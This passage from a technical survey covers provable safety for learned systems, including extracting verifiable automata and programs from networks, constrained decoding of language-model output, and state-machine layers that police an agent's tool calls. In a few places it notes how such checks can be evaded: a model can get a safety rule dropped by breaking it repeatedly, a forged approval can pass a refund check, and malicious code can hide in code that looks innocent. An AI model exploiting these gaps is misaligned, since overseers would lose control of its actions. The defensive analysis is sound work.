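- after the third, 5 × 0.06 + 0.01 = 0.31

The final error can therefore be 31 times the error of a single module. For n modules the bound is ε(Lⁿ − 1)/(L − 1), or nε if L = 1.

| Sensitivity | 3 modules | 5 modules | 10 modules |
|---|---|---|---|
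| 0.5 | 0.0175 | 0.0194 | 0.0200 |
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 7.81 | 24,414 |

These are worst cases, and real errors may partly cancel out. A proof must still cover the worst case, so a builder should use few modules in series and keep their sensitivity low. To keep the final error of the three modules below 0.05, each would need an error of at most 0.05/31, or about 0.0016.

The bound does not apply to modules that make decisions. If a module outputs "change lanes" when the estimated gap exceeds 16 metres, a one-millimetre error can change its output, so its sensitivity is infinite. A proof then has to cover both outputs whenever the gap is close to 16 metres. Ivanov and colleagues deal with wrong predictions about the track in this way.

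A feedback loop has the same problem as a long series, because each tick passes its error to the next. If the sensitivity is 1.1 per tick and each tick adds an error of 0.01, the total error can reach about 1,378 after 100 ticks. The racing car avoids this because its steering corrects deviations. The proof shows that the car is back within a fixed region at the end of each segment, so the next segment starts with the same error bound, however long the track is.

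Without such a proof, an enforcer between two modules can at least guarantee that values stay within a range. If the second module's contract assumes a speed between 0 and 40 metres per second, the enforcer can replace any value outside that range with one inside it, so the assumption holds even after someone retrains the first module. The enforcer cannot guarantee that the speed is accurate, because a reading of 20 passes the check even if the car is travelling at 35.

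## Extracting a state machine or program from a trained network

Instead of dividing a network, a builder can look for a small state machine or program that does the same job. If this program then replaces the network, the builder can prove the safety rule for the code that actually runs. If the network stays in control and the program only describes it, the proof is no better than the match between the two. (Zhu and colleagues' linear programs, which imitate a network, run beside it as backups.)

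### Learning an automaton from queries

A recurrent network resembles a finite-state machine, except that its memory is a vector of numbers and can take a practically unlimited number of values. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, approximate networks that accept or reject words by finite automata. They use L*, an algorithm that Angluin published in 1987, which needs answers to two types of query:

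- **Membership query.** Does the network accept a given word? The software runs the network to find out.
- **Equivalence query.** Does a proposed automaton accept exactly the same words as the network? If not, the answer must include a counterexample, a word on which they differ.

Suppose a network has learned to accept the empty word, 10, 1010 and so on, and to reject everything else. If 1 means that a gate opens and 0 that it closes, these are the sequences in which the two alternate and the gate ends up closed. L* proceeds as follows:

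1. It queries the empty word, 0 and 1. The network accepts only the empty word, so the automaton needs at least two states.
2. It queries 00 and 01, which the network also rejects. L* proposes an automaton that accepts the empty word and goes to a permanent rejecting state after any symbol.
3. The equivalence query returns the counterexample 10, which the network accepts.
4. The proposed automaton is in the same state after 0 as after 1. But if another 0 follows, the network rejects 00 and accepts 10, so these must be different states. L* now tests every word both as it is and with a 0 appended.

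| Word | Accepted | Accepted with 0 appended | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty | yes | no | closed |
| 1 | no | yes | open |
| 0 | no | no | error |
| 10 | yes | no | closed |
| 11, 00, 01 | no | no | error |

Words with the same two answers share a state. The resulting three-state automaton is correct, and L* found it with 11 membership queries and two equivalence queries.

In practice, nobody can answer an equivalence query exactly, because the network has too many possible memory vectors. Weiss and colleagues divide the space of vectors into regions and treat each region as one state, which gives a second automaton. The software searches for a word on which the two automata disagree and runs the network on it. If the automaton from L* is wrong, the word is a counterexample. If the other automaton is wrong, the software splits a region and searches again. It stops when the two automata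 agree, but both may still differ from the network.

The method recovered each of seven benchmark languages, including the one above, in under two seconds. In a harder test with 54 randomly generated languages and a 30-second limit, it found the exact automaton in 36 cases. In one case it stopped too early, returning a two-state automaton that matched the network poorly.

The software also found faults that ordinary tests had missed. One network had correctly classified 40,000 training words and 2,000 test words as valid or invalid email addresses. Within five seconds, the software found that this network accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. But it could not find a good automaton for the network. After three minutes, L* proposed one with 134 states that was hardly more accurate than random guessing.

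### Why close agreement is not a proof

Suppose an extracted machine chooses the same action as the network in 99.9 per cent of steps. With a tick of 10 milliseconds, 1,000 steps take ten seconds. If disagreements are independent, the probability that the two agree on all 1,000 steps is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent.

To have a 99 per cent chance of matching the network at every step for just ten seconds, the extracted machine would have to agree with it in about 99.999 per cent of steps. A tester would need roughly 300,000 steps without a disagreement to establish that rate with 95 per cent confidence.

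Real errors tend to cluster in unusual situations, which makes full agreement more likely in an ordinary run, but safety rules often matter most in those unusual situations. A single different action can also take the system into states the network would never have reached, where the measured agreement no longer applies.

Poor agreement between the extracted machine and the network doesn't affect safety if the machine replaces the network and the builder proves the rule for the machine itself. It may make the system worse at its task, but it cannot invalidate the proof.

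### Turning a network's memory into states

Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, extracted state machines from networks that play Atari video games. Their method has four steps:

1. They run the network and record its memory vectors and the features it computes from each screen image.
2. They train two autoencoders, one for the memory and one for the features. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. In this case, each unit of the compressed form can only be −1, 0 or 1.
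3. They insert the autoencoders into the original network, so that all memory and image information passes through the compressed form. If the score drops, they retrain the combined network to imitate the original.
4. They run the combined network, record which state follows each combination of state and observation, and merge equivalent states.

With 64 units, the compressed memory could take 3⁶⁴ (about 10³⁰) values, but fewer than 400 occurred in Pong. The table shows the best result for each game after merging.

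| Game | Network's score | Machine's score | States | Observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 3 | 10 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | 1 | 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 24 | 1 |
| Boxing | 100 | 100 | 13 | 79 |
| Breakout | 773 | 423 | 8 | 30 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,430 | 6 | 27 |

Some of these machines are simple enough to reveal how the network plays. In Freeway, the network moves up at every step. In Bowling, it ignores the screen and repeats a fixed sequence of actions, which is not immediately obvious from watching it play.

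The loss in Breakout came from a rare situation in which the player has cleared the first board and has to press the fire button to continue. The autoencoders had not learned to reconstruct this situation well, so the machine never pressed the button and time ran out.

The recorded transitions cover only the combinations of state and observation that occurred in the runs, so a builder who wants to verify such a machine has to define what happens in all the others. The machine also depends on a learned labelling function, the neural network layers that turn each image into one of its observations. A proof about Pong's three states therefore does not show that an image of the ball produces the right observation.

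*Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (2020) uses the same technique to extract finite-state controllers for tasks whose rules are written in temporal logic. One of its networks has three compressed memory units and therefore at most 27 memory states, few enough for a model checker to examine them all.

### Distilling a policy into a decision tree

A decision tree compares one input with a threshold at each node, follows the matching branch, and ends at a leaf that specifies an action. If a tree learns only from recordings of the network, its first mistake may lead to a state the recordings do not cover. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) therefore presents VIPER, a method that trains trees in rounds. In each round, VIPER runs the current tree, labels every state it visits with the network's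 preferred action, adds these examples to the training data, and trains a new tree.

VIPER also gives more weight to states in which a mistake could lose more reward. The weight is the network's estimate of the total reward from a state minus its estimate of the total reward after the worst available action. In Pong, this difference is small while the ball is far away and large when the ball is about to pass the paddle. With these weights, a tree of 769 nodes achieved a perfect score, while an older method without them needed 7,967 nodes.

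Bastani and colleagues then verified a tree for a simplified Pong, in which one paddle must keep a ball from hitting the bottom of the screen. Their inductive invariant was that every ball that starts in the upper half of the screen returns there within 40 steps. The tree had 31 nodes and played perfectly in tests, but the SMT solver found a starting position near the edge from which the paddle moved back and forth and could miss the ball. After they added one node, the solver proved in under five seconds that the tree never loses. Making the paddle slightly longer also fixed the problem.

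The original network did not fail from this position, so the extraction apparently introduced the fault. The network may have other faults, but Bastani and colleagues had no way to check. They also compared how long it takes to find how much the inputs can change before the chosen action does. For the large Pong tree, this took under three seconds per state. For a neural network, a verifier took between 12 and 649 seconds for four states and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

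These trees take a few numbers as input, such as the ball's position and speed, instead of the screen image, so a real system would still need a reliable labelling function. Some of the proofs are also narrow. For a cart that balances a pole, the safety proof covers only ten steps of a simplified linear model, while each test game lasted 200 steps.

Harder tasks require larger trees. For a simulated running robot, the tree had 9,757 nodes and earned a reward of 4,014, compared with the network's 4,189. According to *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023), VIPER does not find the best trade-off between size and performance, so smaller trees may be possible. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states that people cannot work through the decisions of a deep tree. A verifier can still analyse such a tree, but a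 human reviewer may be unable to judge whether it is sensible.

### Recovering the algorithm as code

*Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) presents MIPS, software that tries to recover the algorithm a network has learned and write it as a Python program. MIPS trains the smallest recurrent network it can find that solves a task without errors. It simplifies the weights without changing the network's behaviour, then looks for whole numbers or bits encoded in the memory vectors. For example, if a memory value is always 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 or 7.7, it equals 1.5k + 0.2 for k = 1, 2, 4 or 5, so the network is storing the whole number k. Finally, MIPS searches for short formulas that describe how these numbers change.

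For binary addition, the memory vectors formed four clusters, which represent two bits. The extracted program adds the numbers one column at a time, as children learn to. With digits c and d and a carry b, the new digit is 1 if an odd number of the three are 1, and the new carry is 1 if at least two of them are. The researchers used the verification language Dafny to prove that this program correctly adds binary numbers of any length, which no test of the network could have shown.

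MIPS solved 32 of 62 small tasks on lists of numbers. GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's latest model, solved 30 when asked to write the programs from examples. MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo failed. Language models have become much better at programming since, so this comparison is out of date.

The failures are more informative, because every network in the benchmark had learned its task perfectly. MIPS solved addition in base 2 but not in bases 3 to 7, and cumulative addition modulo 3 but not modulo 4 to 8. Michaud and colleagues identify two main causes:

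- **Noise.** The memory vectors are close to a regular pattern, but the software assigns a few of them the wrong whole number. No simple formula then fits the table of transitions.
- **Continuous values.** Some networks store information as fractions. This happened when the task was to find the most frequent number in a list.

They expected better training to fix many of the near misses and hoped to extend the method to transformers, the type of network behind most language models. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) applies program synthesis to attention, which a transformer uses to combine information from different parts of a text.

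In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark, one of Michaud's co-authors, describes this as a general route to safe AI: train a network, extract its algorithm as code, and prove the code correct. He calls binary addition a toy example. He also expects most of a language model's weights to store facts, which would leave a much smaller part to verify. Even if he is right, a proof needs a specification, which addition has, but as with Bollig's pictures of dogs, no one can define a correct answer for most of what language models do.

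### Writing the program without a network

Another proposal, known as constructability, would skip extraction and have language models write an AI system as ordinary code, in small changes that people and other models review and test. Supporters cite the chess program Stockfish, which gained more than 700 rating points before it adopted a neural network in 2020, while its code stayed about the same length.

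Their prototype is less encouraging. It recognises a type of flower by combining small networks for parts such as petals, so it is not yet plain code. Its accuracy was below 80 per cent, whereas a single small network reached 92 per cent. They acknowledge that nobody knows whether plain code can match large networks.

Critics also question whether reviewers could trust the code. One mentioned the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in code that looks innocent. To rule this out, a reviewer has to find practically every bug. The critic suggested strict coding rules, such as a provable limit on every loop and no recursion, which would also make it easier to bound the program's execution time. Another critic asked for a demonstration on text, since success at recognising flowers is weak evidence that the method could replace a language model.

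### Whether a network contains a single program

An extracted program is less convincing as an explanation if the same network can also be read as other algorithms. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested for this in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. They found 85 circuits in it, meaning parts of the network that compute XOR perfectly without the rest. On average, the neurons in each circuit could be read as logic gates in about 536 different ways.

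Outputs alone can't distinguish between these explanations. "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A" agree on all four inputs, although they use different intermediate steps. Researchers therefore also replace a neuron's value with its value from another run and check whether the output changes as the proposed algorithm predicts. Méloux and colleagues tested two XOR algorithms this way. Both passed perfectly, and there were 159 ways to match their steps to neurons.

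The median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons each. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow them to one. These are toy networks, and larger ones may behave differently, but in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers still contained 3,209 perfect circuits. Language models may have the same problem, since *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) reports that different methods can find different circuits for the same behaviour.

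A builder who replaces the network can ignore this ambiguity, because any program that passes the proof is acceptable. It matters if the builder keeps the network and wants to certify or edit one part of it. Editing the neuron that supposedly computes "A and B" may have unexpected effects if another explanation fits equally well.

Finding circuits also takes a lot of computation. The XOR network has 18 connections and therefore 2¹⁸, or 262,144, subsets of connections. With five neurons per hidden layer, it would have 40 connections and about a trillion subsets. Enumerating all the circuits of a complex model is intractable, according to work by Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham that Méloux and colleagues cite. Practical methods instead evaluate components one at a time, which does not guarantee that they find every relevant one. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) aims to find circuits automatically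 and with provable guarantees.

### Networks trained to be readable

Researchers can also train networks so that their circuits are easier to find. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes language models trained with most weights forced to zero, so each neuron has few connections. On a set of simple tasks, the circuits in these models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with similar training loss. Switching off only the neurons in a circuit made the model much worse at the task. This confirms that the model depends on the circuit, but does not show that the circuit has only one correct interpretation.

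*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that many individual non-zero weights in a sparse model had an explanation that passed the study's tests, which was not true of ordinary models. An explanation may not cover everything a weight does, because the same weight can belong to several circuits and play a different role in each.

Sparse models are easier to read but less capable. The 2026 study reports only that they retain "some language modeling capability", and a builder can't simply replace a leading model with one. For ordinary models, researchers would first have to find another way to split up the weights, which is the aim of work such as *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026).

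The 2025 study offers a partial solution to this problem. It trains a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with linear maps that translate between their internal values. Researchers could then study the sparse model to learn about the ordinary one. But training only makes the two models work well together and does not make them identical, so a proof about the sparse model would not cover the ordinary one, just as a proof about an extracted automaton does not cover the network it came from.

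## Restricting a language model's text with an automaton

A control layer can restrict what a language model writes, even though nobody can yet extract a verifiable program from a leading model. The model produces text one token, or word fragment, at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a sampler, which is ordinary code, picks one at random according to these probabilities. In constrained decoding, an automaton tracks the text so far and sets the probability of every token it does not allow next to zero before the sampler picks. This is action masking with one token per tick. It requires no retraining, but the layer needs access to the probabilities, so when a model runs on a company's servers, usually only the company can apply the mask.

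### From a pattern to a table of tokens

Willard and Louf (2023), in *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models*, start from a regular expression, which is a pattern for text. For example, 19[0-9]{2} matches "19" followed by any two digits. Standard software turns such a pattern into a finite automaton that reads characters. The method then has four steps:

1. Before generation, software runs every token through the automaton from every state, character by character, and records the state each token leads to.
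2. For each state, it lists the tokens that lead to a live state. *Automata-Based Steering of Large Language Models for Diverse Structured Generation* (2025) defines a state as live if some path leads from it to an accepting state, in which the text is complete.
3. During generation, the layer looks up the list for the current state, sets the probability of all other tokens to zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1.
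4. The sampler picks a token, and the automaton moves to the recorded state. The special token that ends the text is on the list only in accepting states.

The first step is needed because the automaton reads characters, while the model generates tokens, which often contain several characters. Suppose the vocabulary consists of 1, 2, 9, 19, 52, 95, 195, A and the end token.

| Text so far | Permitted tokens |
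|---|---|
| nothing | 1, 19, 195 |
| 1 | 9, 95 |
| 19 | 1, 2, 9, 19, 52, 95 |
| 19 and one more digit | 1, 2, 9 |
| 19 and two more digits | end token |

The model can write 1952 in four ways, for example as 19 and 52 or as 1, 95 and 2. If the vocabulary had no single digits, the token 195 would lead to a dead end, because no token could supply the last digit. Software can find such dead ends as it does for a shield, by removing states in rounds. They are rare in practice because most vocabularies include a token for every byte.

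With the table, the layer finds the list in the same average time for any vocabulary size. Otherwise it would have to check the whole vocabulary at every step, which is 50,257 tokens for the GPT-2 model in Willard and Louf's tests.

### Nested structures need a stack

Programs often exchange data with language models in JSON, a format that allows lists inside lists to any depth. A finite automaton cannot check that all the brackets match, because a finite number of states cannot track an unlimited number of open brackets. A context-free grammar can describe the nesting with rules that refer to themselves, such as "an item in a list may be another list". The corresponding machine, a pushdown automaton, tracks the nesting with a stack, adding an entry when it enters a nested structure and removing it when it leaves.

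Since the stack can grow without limit, no table can cover all its possible contents. Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *XGrammar*, found that the validity of most tokens depends only on the top entry. Inside a quoted string, the token "cat" is valid whatever surrounds the string. But a token that closes the string, a list and an object at once is valid only if the string is in a list inside an object. XGrammar computes the validity of the first kind of token in advance and checks only the second kind against the full stack. Of the 128,000 tokens in the vocabulary of Meta's Llama 3.1, 1,134 needed this check for JSON. An analysis of what can follow each structure reduced the number to 120.

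Together with other optimisations, this cut the time to compute a mask from 65.8 to 0.018 milliseconds per token. The layer also computes the mask on the CPU while the GPU runs the model. In one test with an 8-billion-parameter model, masking increased the total time per token from 6.2 to 6.3 milliseconds.

Later work has made complex grammars faster to enforce too. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) combines the conditions for all tokens into a single check of the stack, and reports computing masks up to 700 times faster than earlier tools for programming languages and up to 30 times faster for JSON with prescribed fields. The preparation before generation can still be slow, though *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (Park, Zhou and D'Antoni, 2025) made it about 18 times faster. Preparation time matters for software agents because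 their grammars may arrive only at run time, a problem that *XGrammar-2* (2026) addresses. *From Grammar Deltas to Token Masks* (2026) studies grammars that change while the model is generating text.

### What the guarantee covers

*Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) states that if the masking software is exact, any completed text belongs to the language of the grammar. The proof uses another inductive invariant, that the text so far is always the beginning of some valid text. This is true before the first token, and the mask keeps it true after each token. The mask allows the end token only when the text is complete. As with the brake layer, the proof covers any model that could be attached.

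The mask guarantees only the form of the text. Willard and Louf prompted GPT-2 for the year in which the linguist Noam Chomsky was born. Without a mask, the model produced "about 1895". With a mask that required a year beginning with 19, it produced 1952. The format is right, but Chomsky was born in 1928. A mask can ensure that a command to delete a file is well formed, but not that deleting the file is harmless. It can enforce limits that can be checked from the text alone, such as a speed between 0 and 30.

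*The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) therefore scores separately whether the format is valid and whether the values are correct. The two can differ widely. In the Planetarium benchmark, nearly all of GPT-4o's planning files had valid syntax but most were wrong, so a mask that enforces syntax would have prevented few of the errors.

A mask can also force a bad answer. If the grammar for a vehicle's commands contains only "left" and "right", the model must output one of them even if it assigned "stop" a probability of 99 per cent. A builder should therefore include a safe option in every grammar.

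The guarantee covers only completed text, and most systems limit the number of tokens. If the limit cuts off a speed of 12 after the 1, a program that doesn't check whether the text is complete might read the speed as 1. The receiving program therefore has to reject unfinished text. *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (2025) reports that models sometimes repeat themselves endlessly under a mask, and that smaller models do so more often.

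Finishing the text is a liveness property, and the builder can again replace it with a deadline, here a limit on the number of tokens. Software computes the fewest tokens needed to finish from each state of a finite automaton. The mask also forbids any token after which the text could no longer end within the limit. The text will always be complete, although the model may have to end it abruptly.

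Existing software is not always exact. Dong and colleagues point out that Willard and Louf's library, Outlines, could mishandle tokens that span several symbols of a grammar. *JSONSchemaBench* (2025) compared tools on JSON schemas, which prescribe the fields and types of a JSON text. The open-source tool Guidance handled the most schemas in six of eight collections. The closed-source tools came last in all but one collection, but the outputs they produced very rarely broke the schema, apparently because their providers support only features they can enforce reliably. For a control layer, refusing a schema is better than silently ignoring part of it. A builder can also run an ordinary parser on the finished text before anything acts on it, and then has to trust only the parser.

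### How masking distorts the model's choices

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.9 to token A and 0.1 to token B as the first token of a text. Without the mask, the text would be valid with probability 0.01 after A and 0.9 after B. The mask permits both tokens because either can lead to a valid text, so the sampler picks A 90 per cent of the time.

Without a mask, the model writes a valid text that begins with A with probability 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, and one that begins with B with probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. A therefore begins about 9 per cent (0.009/0.099) of the valid texts written without a mask, but 90 per cent of those written with one.

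One can avoid the distortion by letting the model write freely and discarding texts until one is valid. This takes about ten attempts on average in the example, but far too many for long texts with strict grammars. To get the same result in one attempt, the sampler would have to weight each token by

P(token) × c(token),

where P is the model's probability and c is the probability that the text turns out valid if the model continues freely after this token. Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, call c the expected future grammaticality. Masking in effect replaces every c above zero with 1. Computing c exactly would require adding up the probabilities of all possible continuations, and their number grows exponentially with length.

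Park and colleagues demonstrated the effect with Mixtral, an open language model. When they asked it for a binary string that ends with 1, it produced one about 90 per cent of the time. They then added a mask that allowed only 00000 and the 16 five-digit strings that begin with 1, and its success rate fell to 30 per cent. If the model begins with 0, the mask forces it to write 00000, which ends with the wrong digit. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) uses the same grammar to show that a model with no preference among the strings should write 00000 once in 17 attempts, but writes it half the time under the mask.

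*CRANE* (2025) notes that the mask does not change the text if decoding is deterministic and the unmasked text would have been valid. This resembles the transparency that Pinisetty and colleagues require of their enforcers. But when the mask does change the text, tests of the unmasked model poorly predict what the masked model will write.

### Correcting the distortion

Park and colleagues' correction, ASAp, estimates c from repeated attempts. It starts with plain masking, so every permitted token has c = 1. During each attempt, it records how much probability the mask removed and lowers its estimates of c accordingly.

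Suppose that all invalid continuations in the example fail at the second token. After a first attempt that begins with A, the algorithm lowers c(A) to 0.01, because the mask removed 99 per cent of the probability at the second token. The next attempt begins with A with probability 0.009/(0.009 + 0.1), or about 8 per cent. After an attempt that begins with B, the algorithm lowers c(B) to 0.9, and the probability of A rises to the correct 9 per cent.

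The first text is no better than with plain masking, so the method doesn't help a system that needs only one answer. Real texts can also fail in many more places. According to *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024), ASAp slows down when there are many possible errors, because it has to discover each one. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) reports that the results can take thousands of samples to start converging.

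Ctrl-G, which Zhang, Kung and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models*, developed, estimates c in advance. It trains a hidden Markov model on text from the language model. This is a much simpler model that moves at random between a fixed number of hidden states and emits one token in each. Let V_t(z, s) be the probability that a text of n tokens will end in an accepting state if, after token t, the hidden state is z and the automaton's state is s. Software computes it backwards from the last token:

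V_t(z, s) = Σ_z′ p(z′ | z) Σ_x p(x | z′) V_t+1(z′, δ(s, x))

Here x ranges over all tokens, δ(s, x) is the automaton's next state, and V_n is 1 if s is accepting and 0 otherwise. The computing time is proportional to the length of the text, the number of transitions in the automaton and the square of the number of hidden states.

The estimates will be somewhat wrong, because the simple model only approximates the language model. If Ctrl-G estimated c as 0.02 for A and 0.8 for B, it would choose A 18 per cent of the time, which is still much closer to 9 per cent than to 90. Such errors don't affect the guarantee, because any token that cannot lead to an accepting state gets an estimate of exactly zero. The calculation also includes the length limit.

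Zhang and colleagues found that when a sentence had to end with "in the park", a plain masking tool attached the phrase to an unrelated fragment, whereas Ctrl-G wrote "A man and a woman are walking in the park". Their largest model had 7 billion parameters, so it is unclear how well a hidden Markov model can approximate today's leading models. *Tractable Hierarchical Control of Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) extends the approach to automata with a stack.

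*GrammarRL* (2026) instead trains the language model with the mask on and rewards it for the quality of the complete text. As with shields, a model trained this way may come to depend on the mask.

### The dispute over reasoning

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024) found that strict output formats can make language models worse at reasoning, although they sometimes helped with classification, where a short list of allowed answers prevents errors. When the models answered in ordinary language first and then converted the answer to the required format, most did about as well as they did without a format.

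Many researchers blamed the distortion from masking. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) tested this in *The Format Tax* by separating the request for a format from the mask. The table shows averages for six open models on mathematics, science and logic problems, counting correct answers even if their format is invalid.

| Condition | Valid format (%) | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No format requested | – | 61.5 |
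| Format requested, no mask | 55.7 | 57.3 |
| Format requested, with mask | 92.2 | 55.7 |

The request alone accounted for 4.2 percentage points of the loss and the mask for another 1.6, so better sampling could recover only a small part of it. Validity stayed below 100 per cent even with the mask, perhaps partly because some texts reached the length limit.

Three newer commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, lost little or no accuracy when asked for a format. But GPT-5.4 nano's accuracy on mathematics problems dropped by 59 points when a mask enforced XML, another data format. The model filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints", which satisfied the grammar. It had no such problem with JSON, and Lee and colleagues suspect that JSON was the main format covered in its training.

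A theoretical result supports giving models room to reason. According to Lee and colleagues, *CRANE* proves that a model limited to a finite set of outputs, without tokens for reasoning, can solve only problems in the class TC⁰, which circuits with a fixed number of layers can handle. A model normally gets around this limit by writing down intermediate results and reading them again, but it cannot do so under a grammar that permits only the final answer.

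*Capacity, Not Format* (2026) found a similar effect on difficult mathematics problems. GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell to 10 per cent when the software forced it to reply with a function call, because it then wrote only the arguments and no reasoning. The provider's ordinary JSON mode lowered accuracy by 9 points, which was not statistically significant.

The remedy is to let the model reason freely and mask only the part that the rest of the system uses. Lee and colleagues had the open models answer in free text and then convert the answer to the required format in a second step. Compared with answering directly in the format, this significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and reduced it in two. Hidden reasoning before a formatted answer improved accuracy in 43 comparisons and reduced it in 11. Free reasoning does not weaken a control layer's guarantee as long as the software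 discards the reasoning and acts only on the masked part. The same kind of mask can also enforce rules about the order of an agent's actions while the model writes each command ("Governing an agent's tool calls with a state machine").

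## Governing an agent's tool calls with a state machine

An agent is a language model whose output can trigger actions. The model writes a tool call, made up of a function's name and its arguments, and ordinary software executes the call and adds the result to the model's input. A token mask can ensure that the call is well formed, and a control layer between the model and the tools can check whether the call is permitted at this point in the task. Each proposed call is one tick of the control layer. Most agents can wait for the check, so its running time matters less than it would in a car.

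Builders can check an agent's workflow before it runs, check each tool call during the run, or predict violations from records of earlier runs. They can also let a state machine direct the work and call the model only for certain steps.

### A refund agent

Suppose an online shop uses an agent for refunds. The agent may refund only a customer's own order, and only after identifying the customer and getting approval. The money must go to the original payment method or to a gift card in the customer's account. The layer has three states and allows messages to the customer in all of them.

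| State | Permitted tool calls | Event that changes the state |
|---|---|---|
| Unidentified | Find a customer | The search finds a customer: go to *identified* |
| Identified | Read one of this customer's orders | The customer approves a refund: go to *confirmed* |
| Confirmed | Read one of this customer's orders; pay the approved refund, if the payment method is allowed | The shop pays the refund: return to *identified* |

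The layer also stores the customer's number and the order and payment method the customer approved. A customer who paid for order 1001 by card now gives her email address and asks for a refund of the order to her PayPal account.

| Tick | State | Call the model proposes | What the layer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unidentified | Read order 1001 | Replaces it: discards the call and has the model generate another, a search for the customer by email, which it executes |
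| 2 | Identified | Read order 1001 | Executes it |
| 3 | Identified | Refund order 1001 to PayPal | Blocks it and gives the model the reason |
| 4 | Confirmed | Refund order 1001 to the card | Executes it |

In tick 1, the model's input need not contain any trace of the discarded call. After tick 3, the input contains a refusal, and the model has to decide what to do next. Before tick 4, it asks the customer whether the card is acceptable, and the customer approves.

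The warehouse cart's layer could always replace a forbidden command with "motor off". An agent's layer has no default action that would move the task forward, so it relies on the model to propose a useful alternative. If the model doesn't propose one, the layer can still block the forbidden call and execute nothing in its place.

The approval should come from a button in the shop's interface. If it comes from the model's output instead, the layer can move to *confirmed* even though the customer never approved.

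### Checking the workflow before the agent runs

Many agents follow a workflow graph written by their programmer. Each node is a step, such as a call to the model or a tool, and the edges show which steps can follow. AgentProof, one of the systems that Dantas and colleagues review, extracts this graph from programs written in four popular frameworks. It checks the graph for structural defects and compiles rules about the order of steps into finite automata. Model checking then shows whether any path through the graph breaks a rule.

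As in the brake layer's free-input proof, the search must allow the language model to return any answer at any time. Suppose the refund workflow prompts the model with "Has the customer identified herself?" and goes straight to the refund step if the answer is yes. The search includes both answers in every state, so it finds a path from the start to a refund without identification, even though a programmer may consider the question a safeguard.

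AgentProof found structural defects in 27 per cent of 18 workflows (about five) and violations of a policy that requires a human checkpoint in 55 per cent (about ten). Eighteen workflows are too few to estimate how common these defects are. Checking took less than a second for graphs of up to 5,000 nodes, which is plausible because, with a four-state automaton, such a graph has at most 20,000 pairs of node and automaton state to search.

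AgentVerify also places an oracle inside a finite-state machine. It has separate LTL rules for the agent's memory, tool calls, use of stored skills and the points at which a person must take over, so a builder can change one group of rules without rewriting the others. Dantas and colleagues rate the study as having a high risk of bias, a category that includes early work with limited evaluations.

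These checks need a fixed graph, but many agents have only a single node in which the model may call any tool, with an edge from that node back to itself. Almost any rule about the order of calls then fails, because the oracle can start with the forbidden call. The builder has to add a layer that checks calls at runtime, and can then verify that layer instead of the graph.

### Checking each call during the run

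AgentSpec does this with rules made of a trigger, a condition and a response. For the refund agent, a refund call could trigger a rule that blocks the call if no approval is on record. Evaluating a rule takes milliseconds. According to Dantas and colleagues, AgentSpec prevented more than 90 per cent of unsafe executions by agents that write code, and all hazardous actions in tests with simulated robots.

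*LogicGuard* (Gokhale, Srivastava and Bullo, 2025), developed for household tasks and the video game Minecraft, compiles LTL rules into automata. If an action would break a rule, LogicGuard reports the rule to the model, which has to choose again. After each run, a second language model reads the record and proposes new rules, mostly to save effort, such as one that forbids making a wooden pickaxe when the agent already has one. On 100 household tasks, LogicGuard raised the completion rate by 25 per cent over an existing planner.

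The software drops a rule that the model triggers too often, in case the rule is too strict. This is sensible for rules about pickaxes, but a model could remove a safety rule by repeatedly trying to break it. A builder who adopts this design therefore has to exempt safety rules from being dropped.

Agent-C, described by Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, can also compare the data in different calls. It records every call with its arguments, its output and relevant facts from the tools' databases, such as who placed an order. One of its rule types, "before", could express the refund agent's first condition as follows:

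∀t: callₜ = read order o → ∃t′ < t: callₜ′ = find customer ∧ outputₜ′ = owner(o)

Before the agent reads an order, a search must have returned that order's owner. Other rule types require a later call, a sequence of two calls, or a condition on one or all calls to a tool. The rule language has no "next" operator, so it cannot express a rule about the call immediately after another.

For each proposed call, Agent-C does the following:

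1. It appends the call to the record of the run.
2. It translates the record and the rules into one logical formula.
3. It asks an SMT solver whether any continuation of the record could satisfy the formula.
4. If so, it executes the call. Otherwise it discards the call and has the model generate another.

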